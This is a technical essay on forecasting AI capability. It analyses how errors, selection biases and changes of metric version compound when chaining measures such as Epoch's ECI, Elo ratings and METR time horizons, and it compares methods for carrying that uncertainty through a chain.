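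Counting reinforcement learning in the total doesn't solve the problem. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, then 10, then 100. The total rises from 101 to 110 and then to 200. The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 0.12 doublings to total compute, and the second adds 0.86. If both increases improve the model equally, progress per doubling of total compute looks about seven times faster in the first step. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts that growth will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of spending. A link fitted while that share was tiny would be too steep for later years.

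Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers, which training FLOP does not include. OpenAI's "Pro" versions work longer on each question. In the September table, the Pro version scores 0.3 points above the ordinary one for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Five of the 13 record-setters in Epoch's line for reasoning models are OpenAI Pro versions, but METR's list of measured models contains none. A chain that extends the record ECI and converts it to a time horizon with a link fitted to ordinary versions would therefore predict horizons up to 0.6 doublings too long for the ordinary model.

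"Compute" covers several quantities, and changes in their mix affect both the level and the slope of a trend. Reinforcement learning and longer answering time raise capability for a given amount of pretraining, and their share of compute keeps changing, so the gain differs from model to model.

### Elo ratings depend on the rivals

Elo ratings, the intermediate measure in two of the chains that Pimpale and colleagues tested, come from matches between pairs of models. The formula gives the chance that model A beats model B as

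1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference between ratings matters, so a leaderboard has to choose its own zero point. If it chooses a new one, every rating shifts by the same amount, which is a pure change of level.

A change in the pool of rivals can also alter the rating gaps between models. Suppose that A and B split their direct matches evenly, but A beats a third model 64% of the time and B beats it 76% of the time. Those rates correspond to leads of 100 and 200 points, so the matches against the third model put B 100 points ahead of A, while the direct matches put them level. The published gap falls between the two, depending on how many matches of each kind people have judged. As the third model plays more often, B's lead over A grows, although neither model has changed.

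A model's Elo rating can depend on which rivals it faces, because people's preferences don't follow the Elo formula exactly. One reason is that some models write in a style that people like more than their answers deserve. An Elo trend fitted to matches against 2024 rivals therefore forecasts a rating against those rivals, but a 2026 rating comes from matches against different ones.

### Whether capability has units at all

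In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued that none of these versions is the correct one. Lewis asks for an interval scale, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount. Degrees Celsius form such a scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Without an interval scale, a claim that AI progress is speeding up has no fixed meaning. A test that ranks models correctly can show which is better, but measuring how much better requires a nearly law-like relation between the test and the thing it measures.

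The ECI's units come from an assumed S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves fit benchmark scores about as well but would give different distances. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. Lewis replaced each ECI score with the model's rank and found that the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores.

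Lewis argues that the hour, the natural unit for time horizons, is the wrong unit for capability. METR's time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all of AI's history up to Claude Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. Lewis suggests instead that people's completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so a steady gain in ability shows up as exponential growth in hours. On METR's suite, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

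Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration comes partly from the tests. The easiest quarter or so of METR's suite consists of short, single-step tasks, and most of the rest are longer projects. Long projects separate models more sharply. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten steps right in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Frontier models' progress through the suite steepened at about the point where the short tasks give way to long projects. The mix of tests in the ECI changed in a similar way when benchmark makers released many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If both measures began to include reasoning models and reasoning tests at about the same time, the two accelerations count as a single piece of evidence.

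Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Steeper benchmarks alone don't prove an artefact, because the ECI's formula allows for slope, and a real speed-up in reasoning would also attract new reasoning tests. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, fits Lewis's account, but it also fits Epoch's view that the benchmark's restrictive setup held reasoning models back. nostalgebraist's finding that OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's a year later points to the way companies trained their models, but it doesn't show whether those models became better in general or mainly at the kind of work the tests contain. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November update gives that caution some support, reporting that METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

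A forecaster's best reply is that a chain doesn't need a true scale, only a stable mapping in which the same score continues to correspond to the same time horizon. Let f be the link from date to index and g the link from index to time horizon. Relabel the index with any function h that keeps the models in order. The first link becomes h(f(x)), the second becomes g(h⁻¹(z)), and the chain as a whole is still g(f(x)). Epoch AI makes a related concession that other quantities need not be linear in ECI units. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* likewise needed only a relation between two columns of numbers, not a theory of what either measures.

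The reply works for converting a score into a time horizon, but less well for extending a trend. Forecasters usually extend a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. If an index rose from 140 to 154 over the past year, a straight line gives 168 in a year and 196 in three years. Squaring the scores keeps the models in the same order, but a straight line through the squares, converted back, gives 167 and 190. The 6-point gap at three years equals 1.2 doublings. Past data can favour one scale if the trend was straighter on it, but Lewis's objection still applies to the years ahead.

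### A link fitted on one version and fed values from the next

The mapping also has to stay the same from one version to the next. Suppose a forecaster fits a link on old data in which GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and each ECI point adds 0.2 doublings of the time horizon. If the forecaster expects a model to score 170, which is 20 points above GPT-5, the link adds four doublings and gives a forecast of 36.5 hours.

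Epoch then changes its method, and METR moves to TH1.1. If the new index stretches distances above GPT-5 by a hypothetical 10%, the same model now scores 172. This stretch is much smaller than the one among the 2023 models. On TH1.1, GPT-5's time horizon is 3 hours 23 minutes, and this example assumes that METR's change lengthens every time horizon by the same factor.

| ECI fed into the link | GPT-5's time horizon in the link | Doublings per point | Forecast |
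|---|---|---|---|
| Old (170) | Old suite | 0.2 | 36.5 hours |
| New (172) | Old suite | 0.2 | 48 hours |
| New (172) | TH1.1 | 0.2 | 71 hours |
| New (172) | TH1.1 | 0.182 (refitted) | 54 hours |

The first and last rows are each correct for the versions they use. The second forecast, 48 hours, is a third too long for the old suite, but if METR then reports 54 hours on the new one, it will look accurate because one mismatch offsets most of the other. In the third row, the forecaster updates the starting point but keeps the old slope. That forecast is also a third too long, and the error grows with every point the index gains.

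## Which models, tasks and benchmarks enter the data

A forecaster who fits both links to matching versions of the ECI and the time horizon still relies on other people's choices of models, tasks and benchmarks. Those choices can bias the data, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Suppose each measured time horizon has a random error of 0.5 doublings, and the choice of models makes every measurement 0.5 doublings too long. An average over ten models is then typically off by 0.52 doublings, and an average over a hundred by 0.50.

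### Record-setting models are partly lucky

Forecasts of the frontier often use only models that beat every earlier release. A model can set a record because it is better or because its measurement errors happened to be favourable, so record results tend to be too high. If five models are equally able and METR measures each time horizon with a standard error of 0.5 doublings, the highest of the five results is on average 0.58 doublings too high, or about 1.5 times the true value. The table gives the same factor for other cases.

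| Equally able models measured | Error of 0.5 doublings | Error of 0.9 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The bias from selecting the model with the longest measured time horizon grows with the number of models measured and with the noise in the measurements, which is greatest for the newest models. Cotra's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.9 doublings. If the typical error rose from 0.5 to 0.9 doublings over two years, with five equal contenders each time, selection alone would add 0.23 doublings a year to the trend, or about 8% of a growth rate of three doublings a year.

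The factors in the table are upper limits, because real models differ in ability. If each of the five models were truly half a doubling better than the next, the best result would be only about 8% too high. METR also gives every model the same tasks, and errors shared by all the models don't favour any of them.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a much stronger effect among more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They estimated each model's general ability after accounting for its size, its tuning and who had submitted it. When ranked by these estimates, only one of the about 40 models in the leaderboard's original top 1% was still in the top 1%, while 64% of the models in the bottom 1% remained there. Many entries are variants of the same few base models, so they are probably closer in ability than frontier models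 from competing companies, and luck affects their order more.

A record score inflated by luck can also keep later, better models from setting records. If the ECI record is 3 points too high and the frontier gains 15 points a year, for more than two months a typical new frontier model won't beat the record, even though it is better than the record-holder. A fit to records alone leaves those models out.

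The next record METR publishes will also contain some luck, so a forecast of that record should include it, but a forecast of how much work an AI can do should correct for the luck.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

A developer can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of Elo ratings, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard's operators replied that a developer who submits fewer models than a competitor isn't being treated unfairly. But equal access wouldn't remove the bias, because every developer could publish its luckiest result.

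Developers can also choose among benchmarks. When two models have only one benchmark in common, as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the February forecasts, it is hard to tell from an index whether one model is better or its developer chose more favourable tests.

Suppose a model takes eight benchmarks and the developer publishes the best four. If the ECI implied by each result has a random error of 5 points, the published results overstate the model's ECI by 3.6 points on average, or about 0.7 doublings of time horizon. If the developer runs 16 benchmarks and publishes the best eight, the average overstatement is 3.8 points.

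Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores. It also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and it includes these whether or not they are favorable to the model. In the example, adding four such scores to the developer's four would cut the error to 1.8 points. The bias would also matter less if every developer selected its scores to the same degree, because the ECI only compares models with one another. It matters most when some developers select more than others, or when selection becomes more common over time.

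Some developers withhold results for other reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Such redactions could hide strong results as easily as weak ones, so missing data don't always make a developer look too good.

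### Models that METR has not measured

METR warns that its list of time horizons does not cover all of the most capable models. Once a model is public, METR publishes every estimate it is confident in, including disappointing ones. It chooses each model's agent setup on a small, separate set of tasks before running the main suite, so that a lucky choice of setup doesn't raise the final estimate.

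The bias comes from which models METR tests. METR favours models that matter for judging risk, and because most of its tasks are private, it can test an open model only after finding a host that keeps no data. The measured models are therefore mostly leading ones, and a link fitted to them may not hold for small or cheap models.

METR's coverage also has gaps in time. On 6 October 2026, Metavert found that the last update logged on METR's time-horizon page was from 8 May. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, five months is 1.2 doublings. METR tested some models during the gap but gave them no time horizon. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this mainly on one task, a challenge to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

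Models that are too strong for the suite cause a more predictable bias. Suppose models with an ECI of 160 have time horizons centred on 16 hours, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings. Half of them lie above 16 hours, where METR's older suite gave no reliable figure. If the forecaster drops those models, the rest average about 12 hours. The fitted line is then too flat at the top, so forecasts for stronger models are too short. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one caused by record-setters' luck, but the two need not be equal in size.

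### New benchmarks for old ones

A benchmark stops distinguishing between new models once nearly all of them score close to full marks. Epoch AI therefore looks for unsaturated benchmarks, and METR has had to design increasingly long tasks.

This turnover weakens the connection between old and new models. In one recent data set of the kind used for the ECI, only 6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a score, and the average model has about six scores. Eight of its older question-answering benchmarks have no results for any model released after mid-2024. An index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model only through models released in between that were scored on both old and new benchmarks. If ten models were scored on both, and each set of benchmarks places a model on the index with an error of 3 points, the estimated offset between the sets has an error of about 1.3 points,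 or a quarter of a doubling. Each further replacement of the benchmarks adds another such error.

Choosing benchmarks because current models do badly on them also creates a bias. Suppose a benchmark maker writes 1,000 questions, and two equally able models each answer a random half of them correctly. If the maker keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% on the finished benchmark and the second about 50%. If the first was the best model when the maker chose the questions and the second came out a month later, the second would look like a large advance. Choosing whole benchmarks instead of questions has a weaker effect in the same direction. Lewis suspects that an artefact is behind the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon, and this effect could contribute to that artefact.

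Nearly all replacement benchmarks still have answers that a computer can check, because other kinds of work are expensive to score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam reports that the task lengths OpenAI measured in its internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Adding more computer-checkable tasks would not reveal this gap between benchmark results and performance on real work.

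### Training on tasks like those in the test

In METR's original suite, only 14 tasks had estimated human completion times between one and four hours, where the best models' time horizons fell for much of 2025. These 14 are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. Most of the suite's longer tasks come from HCAST, a benchmark with public descriptions of every task. A developer could buy or generate similar problems, train a model on them, and lengthen its time horizon without improving it as much at other work.

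A critic described this route in a post on how to game METR's chart, but did not accuse any company of taking it. Companies want their models to be good at coding and security work anyway, and OpenAI has said it trains its Codex models for such work. The resulting bias is the same whatever a company's motive.

Training choices can also make a model look worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours but on none of those of two to four hours, which pulled its time horizon down to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly security contests. The critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, the low figure reflected that choice more than a limit on how long a task the model could complete.

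How much a developer could gain depends on which tasks improve. Lewis estimates that a model has to solve another 6% of METR's tasks to double its time horizon, so solving two more of the roughly 230 tasks would add only about 0.15 doublings. The longest tasks count for much more, as Barry found when removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%.

The critic also argued that METR's method almost guarantees an exponential trend because it assumes a logistic success curve. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that many other curves give the same trend, and demonstrated one. Another commenter cited the six-year record and similar trends in other data sets. These replies give good reason to believe that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they don't show how much of the growth comes from training on similar tasks. Keeping tasks private prevents developers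 from training on the exact problems, but not on problems of the same type.

If training raises a model's scores on the ECI's benchmarks but not on METR's tasks, a chain predicts too long a time horizon, and if it raises only the METR results, the prediction is too short. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, a chain would predict time horizons that are too long for those models.

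### Links fitted to different groups of models

The two links of a chain are often fitted to different groups of models. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, fitted their first link to frontier models and their second to all models. This works only if frontier models and other models with the same score would get the same result at the next step.

Suppose small models have time horizons half a doubling shorter than frontier models with the same ECI, perhaps because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. Suppose also that each ECI point adds 0.2 doublings to the time horizon in both groups. A forecaster who fits one line to five small models with an ECI of 140 and five frontier models with an ECI of 150 gets a slope of 0.25 doublings per point. The forecast for a frontier model with an ECI of 165 is then 0.75 doublings too long, a factor of 1.7. If both groups had covered the same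 range of scores, the slope would have been right, and the forecast would have been a quarter of a doubling too short. Using ten times as many models in the same proportions would give the same errors.

A related problem is that record-setting models tend to have been lucky on the ECI's benchmarks, and this luck mostly doesn't carry over to METR's tasks. If five models are equally able and each ECI score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Converting that score to a time horizon at 0.2 doublings per point makes the horizon about 1.4 times too long.

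Mixing model sizes can also change a trend's slope. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much score growth on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has accelerated. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with only public models, only Anthropic's Opus models, and only the largest model family available at each date. The data also fit a one-time jump well when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

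The recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year. If both estimates start from the same earlier rate of about 15 points a year, the second gives about 25. At 0.2 doublings per point, the time horizons from the two trends differ by a factor of 1.8 after one year. The forecaster has to decide whether the jump to a larger model is a one-time event or will recur, and the chart has too few models to settle this.

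### Whether one score fits every developer

A chain through a single index assumes that one number describes every developer's models equally well. Hardy and colleagues found good evidence for a strong general ability in their data on open models. The relation between this ability and model size was very stable, with a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The relation between raw benchmark scores and size had a reliability of only 0.53, although the two figures were calculated somewhat differently. An estimate of general ability is therefore probably a safer intermediate measure than a raw benchmark score.

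But the developer still matters. In the same data, who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. After Hardy and colleagues controlled for general ability, a model's skill at following instructions depended almost entirely on how its developer had tuned it, and hardly at all on its size.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern among leading models, which it named "Claudiness". It was the strongest pattern in their benchmark scores after general capability. Claude models do better on software tasks that require a series of actions, and worse on mathematics, than their general capability suggests. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of OpenAI's o3 on olympiad mathematics but behind it on SWE-bench and METR's tasks.

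A four-scale version of the ECI also supports the idea that models have separate abilities. It predicted scores left out of the fit better than a one-scale version did, by about 30 standard errors. But the data alone could not determine the four scales, and repeated runs gave different ones until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less expert people on every scale and that new releases in a model family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the scale for agentic work, although the results for frontier models did not change.

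METR's suite is mostly software work, so a single link would tend to underestimate the time horizons of Claude models. If a Claude model's software ability is 4 points above its ECI, the prediction is 0.8 doublings too short. Predictions that forecasters made before METR's measurements fit this pattern in part, since they were too short for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and too long for Gemini 3 Pro. But they were also too short for GPT-5.2, and the line fitted in hindsight to Donahue's data slightly overestimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. Five or six models with such wide intervals are too few to distinguish a developer's pattern from noise.

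A forecaster could replace the general ECI with Epoch's separate index for software engineering, which is closer to what METR tests but uses fewer benchmarks. If each benchmark places a model with an independent error of 5 points, a general index based on eight benchmarks has an error of 1.8 points, and a software index based on two, the minimum that Epoch allows, has an error of 3.5. In this example, the software index gives the better forecast only for models whose software ability differs from their general ability by more than about 3 points.

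## Methods for carrying uncertainty through a chain

A forecaster can calculate a chain's central value in one line. Calculating a range around it is harder, and the available methods leave out different errors. None accounts for luck in record-setting results or a change of test suite unless the forecaster adds that error by hand.

### Multiplying errors by slopes

The delta method treats each fitted curve as a straight line near the forecast point and multiplies errors by the slope of that line. The variance formula for the illustrative chain comes from this method. The calculation can be done by hand, and it shows which slope contributes most to the variance.

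The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* applies the method in reverse to find how precisely one score determines a model's ECI. It divides the scatter of real scores around a benchmark's S-curve by the curve's slope. A score of 50% on a private set of FrontierMath's hardest problems gives an ECI of 161.6 with an error of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an error of 4 points. At 0.2 doublings of time horizon per ECI point, those errors are 0.15 and 0.8 doublings.

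The delta method gives an error of 4 ECI points in both directions because it replaces the curve with a straight line. The post's figures imply that scores scatter by about 3.9 percentage points. On the actual curve, a rise from 95% to 98.9% adds 7.6 ECI points, while a fall to 91.1% removes only 3.0. Near the ends of an S-curve, the delta method can therefore understate the error in one direction by almost half. It also can't reproduce the long tail of late dates in a forecast.

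### Simulating the chain

A Monte Carlo simulation runs the chain many times with random inputs. In each run, the forecaster randomly samples a line from date to ECI, a line from ECI to time horizon and a residual for each, then calculates the time horizon. After 10,000 runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results bound the 90% interval. *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026) describes a similar method in weather forecasting, where forecasters sample likely states of the atmosphere and run each one through a complex simulation. Because every run uses the real curves, the method works with S-curves, spending limits and threshold dates.

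The forecaster has to draw the slope and intercept of a fitted line together, because a line that is too steep usually has an intercept that is too low. For example, if ten models have ECI scores spread evenly from 130 to 148 and residuals of half a doubling, the slope has a standard error of 0.028 doublings per point, and the intercept (the line's value at an ECI of zero) has one of 3.8 doublings. At an ECI of 139, in the middle of the data, the line's standard error is only 0.16 doublings. Drawing the slope and intercept independently would raise it to 5.4 doublings, and the 90% interval would extend a factor of several hundred in each direction instead of 1.2. Measuring ECI from the average of the data instead of from zero makes the two errors uncorrelated, so the slope and intercept can then be drawn separately.

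Errors in different links can be correlated, for example when both slopes were fitted to data from the same models. A simulation includes that correlation only if the forecaster specifies it.

### A simulated chain from 2023

Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecasts when AI will bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out its central idea, which is to estimate how much compute a model needs before a trained expert can't tell its work from a human's. The chain has five steps:

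1. A scaling law that DeepMind fitted to more than 400 language models, known as Chinchilla, predicts from training compute how far a model's loss lies above the lowest possible value.
2. The excess loss determines how much text an ideal judge would need to recognise the AI. Halving the excess doubles the text.
3. A slowdown factor, with a median of 53, allows for human judges needing more text than an ideal one.
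4. The result must reach a threshold based on the length of a scientific paper. Epoch gave this threshold an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.
5. Projections of spending, hardware and algorithms give the year in which a training run could reach the required compute.

Each run of the simulation draws a value for every uncertain input and records the year. With Epoch's default values, the 10th percentile is 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084.

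The scaling law greatly magnifies the uncertainty in the threshold. With Chinchilla's exponents, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, excess loss falls only as the 0.15th power of compute, so a threshold ten times longer requires about three million times as much compute. The table gives delta-method estimates of how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in required compute. It leaves out two later adjustments by Epoch, one to account for transformative AI not having arrived by 10^25 FLOP and one to shift the requirements downwards.

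| Input | 80% range | Resulting range in required compute | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in tokens | 2,000 to 222,000 | 13 orders of magnitude | 42% |
| Slowdown factor | 6.6 to 433 | 12 orders of magnitude | 33% |
| Scaling exponents | 0.28 to 0.40 (size), 0.22 to 0.34 (data) | 10 orders of magnitude | 24% |

The threshold is the largest source of uncertainty, and the slowdown factor is nearly as large. Both came from polls of Epoch's own staff, so about three quarters of the variance reflects judgement rather than measurement. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested both on an interactive version whose median was 2033. Raising both ends of the threshold's range tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction made little difference, because the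 model assumes a 10^25 FLOP run has already fallen short.

Epoch's description gives a standard deviation for each parameter of the scaling law but no covariances. Drawing the parameters separately produces curves that do not match the models the law was fitted to. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, raising the size exponent by one standard deviation without changing its coefficient cuts the part of the loss that depends on model size by a factor of 3.5. When Epoch refitted the law in 2024 with a few outliers included, the coefficient for data was 12,529 with a standard error of 61,557, although the exponents had standard errors of 0.04 or less. Drawing that coefficient on its own from a normal distribution would give a negative value, which is impossible, in about 42% of runs.

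### Resampling the models

A joint bootstrap takes the relations between errors from the data. The forecaster resamples the models and refits every link to each new sample:

1. Put all the models in one table, with a row for each model and columns for release date, ECI and time horizon. Leave blanks where a value is missing.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement until the new table is as long as the old one. Draw closely related models, such as versions of one base model, as a group.
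3. Pick out the record-setters in the new table and fit the line from date to ECI. Fit the line from ECI to time horizon to the drawn models that have both values.
4. Predict the ECI at the target date and add a residual. Convert the result to a time horizon and add a residual from that link, taking both residuals from the same model where possible.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

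An unusual model that steepens both lines does so in the same samples, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess the correlation between the slopes. The interval also includes uncertainty about which models set the records, because these differ between samples. However, regression dilution flattens the slope in nearly every sample, so the whole distribution is too low. An error that affects every row, such as a task suite that makes all time horizons too long, doesn't change the width of the interval.

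Bootstrapping over models requires models with data for every link in the chain. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) covers 62 notable AI systems, only seven of which had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates but no METR time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. A bootstrap sample of the seven complete systems contains fewer than five different systems on average, and resampling cannot show how open-weight models would have done on METR's tasks.

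In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 samples for their forecasts of agent benchmarks. They note that the median bootstrap forecast doesn't always equal the forecast from the full data. A large gap between the two suggests that a few models determine the fit.

### When a prediction becomes an input

Many models with a measured time horizon lack an ECI score, so some forecasters fit a link to predicted inputs, for example by filling the gaps with values from the ECI trend over time. Standard software treats these predictions as exact measurements and reports a standard error that is too small. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel published the usual correction in 1985. It scales the uncertainty of the first fit by the second fit's sensitivity to it, and adds the result to the second fit's variance. A further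 term accounts for errors that the two fits share.

For two straight lines fitted to different models, when all the inputs to the second line are predictions from the first, the corrected standard error is

√(q₂² + (b₂q₁/b₁)²)

where b₁ and b₂ are the slopes from date to ECI and from ECI to time horizon, q₁ is the standard error of b₁, and q₂ is the uncorrected standard error of b₂. With slopes of 15 and 0.2 and standard errors of 2 and 0.03, the correction raises 0.03 to 0.04.

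Putting that 0.04 into the variance formula as if the slopes were independent overstates the chain's uncertainty. If the first slope is too steep, the predicted ECI scores are spread too widely and the second slope comes out too flat by the same proportion, so the two errors cancel in the product. The chain's growth rate is then uncertain by 0.45 doublings a year, whereas treating the slopes as independent would give 0.72.

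The correction accounts only for uncertainty in the first fit. It doesn't fix a slope that noise in measured ECI scores has flattened, and it doesn't help if the imputed models differ from the rest.

### Fitting everything at once

A joint Bayesian model treats true capabilities, task difficulties, slopes and trends as unknowns and estimates them together from all the data. It produces many draws, each a complete and consistent set of values for the unknowns. Moss's reanalysis of METR's data used such a model, so uncertainty about an AI's ability carries directly into the trend.

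A joint model can also remove regression dilution if the forecaster has described the noise correctly, because it links the time horizon to an AI's true capability and treats the benchmark scores as noisy evidence of that capability. Moss treated the human time for each task as exact, and warned that this made the intervals too narrow. Ignoring the error in those times may matter a great deal for frontier models, judging by the corrections in Barry's note for METR.

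The Bayesian version of the ECI covers only part of the chain, but a forecaster can carry its posterior draws into the next link. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. If a benchmark is harder than Epoch thinks, every model that took it is more capable than estimated. Drawing each model's ECI separately from its published interval loses this correlation, so a forecaster should use complete draws, each of which includes every model's score.

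*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* carries uncertainty through to forecast dates. In each draw, its model identifies the record-setters, extends their trend at its recent rate and calculates when the trend reaches each level of human performance. However, four of the ten runs settled on a solution that placed the human levels on the agentic work scale about 2.7 units lower on average than the other solution did, and some forecast dates moved by years. Both solutions fitted the scores equally well, and a forecaster who had done only one run would have seen only one of them.

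In a joint model, later measurements also change the estimates of earlier quantities in the chain. Suppose a model's ECI is uncertain by 3 points, and the link to time horizon and METR's measurement each have an error of half a doubling. If METR then reports a time horizon one doubling longer than predicted, the joint fit raises the model's ECI by about 2 points. This uses the data well if the link is right, but if it is wrong, the error spreads to the capability scores. Fitting each link separately as well, and looking for large differences from the joint fit, is therefore worthwhile.

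*BRIDGE* (2026) fits one item response model to successes and failures on tasks from several benchmarks, then converts the estimated task difficulties to hours by relating them to human completion times. The conversion is therefore estimated from tasks with human times, and the number of such tasks can grow much faster than the number of frontier models. The method still assumes that tasks that take humans longer are also harder for an AI.

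### Using the record of past errors

A forecaster can also base the width of an interval on past errors rather than on the parts of the chain, by collecting earlier forecasts made in the same way and measuring how far each one missed. This captures errors that nobody thought to model, including changes of trend, as long as they appear in the record.

If the next forecast is as likely as any of the n before it to have the largest miss, its miss will be smaller than the largest past miss with probability n/(n + 1). Five published predictions of time horizon can be checked against METR's measurements, and the largest miss was 0.9 doublings. An interval of 0.9 doublings either way, a factor of 1.9, should therefore contain the next result about 83% of the time. A 90% interval would require nine past forecasts.

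Those five came from only two fits, started from known benchmark scores and could not include a result too long for METR's suite to measure. The record has only a handful of forecasts that start from a date a year ahead, and the same 2024 speed-up affected most of them.

### What other fields do

Astronomers use a chain of measurements called the cosmic distance ladder to find how fast the universe is expanding. Geometry gives the distance to nearby Cepheids, stars that pulse at a rate related to their true brightness. Cepheids give the distances of galaxies in which certain supernovae have exploded, and those supernovae give the distances of galaxies too remote for Cepheids. In 2022 the SH0ES team fitted all of these steps together with a full covariance matrix, so that the fit accounted for the effect of an error in the Cepheid calibration on every distance that relied on it.

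An AI forecaster can fit all the steps together, as the SH0ES team did for the cosmic distance ladder, but has less data linking one step to the next. The SH0ES team had 42 supernovae in galaxies with measured Cepheids, whereas Costa found seven AI systems with data on both compute and time horizon. Cepheids in distant galaxies also obey nearly the same physics as those nearby, while AI developers keep changing how they train models. Even a complete fit can leave out an error that nobody has identified. The ladder gives an expansion rate of 73.0 ± 1.0 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while the Planck satellite's observations of the early universe imply 67.4 ± 0.5, and the SH0ES team could not explain the gap.

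The OECD's PISA study tests 15-year-olds around the world, and only some of its questions are the same from one test year to the next. The estimated difficulty of the shared questions shifts a little between years, which adds a link error to any comparison. In its simplest form, the link error is the standard deviation of those shifts divided by the square root of the number of shared questions. The OECD adds its square to the variance of any change between years. For reading between 2012 and 2015, when most countries moved from paper to computers, the link error was about 5.3 points. If a country's score had a standard error of 3 points in each year, the standard error of the change was 6.8 points, compared with 4.2 without the link error. Testing more students doesn't reduce the link error, because every student's result depends on the same link.

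Models measured on both of METR's first two suites serve the same purpose as the shared questions. Costa compared seven of them and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. PISA's link error is a fixed number of points, but the error from this slope grows with the size of the forecast gain. Over that interval, a gain of 3 doublings on the old suite converts to between 3.1 and 4.2 on the new one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take between 23 and 31 shared systems, or fewer if METR chose them to span the whole range of old scores.

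The closest counterpart to the ECI is medicine's surrogate outcome, a quick measurement used in place of the result patients care about. Heart-attack survivors with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The correlation across patients was real, but it did not predict what would happen when a treatment changed the surrogate.

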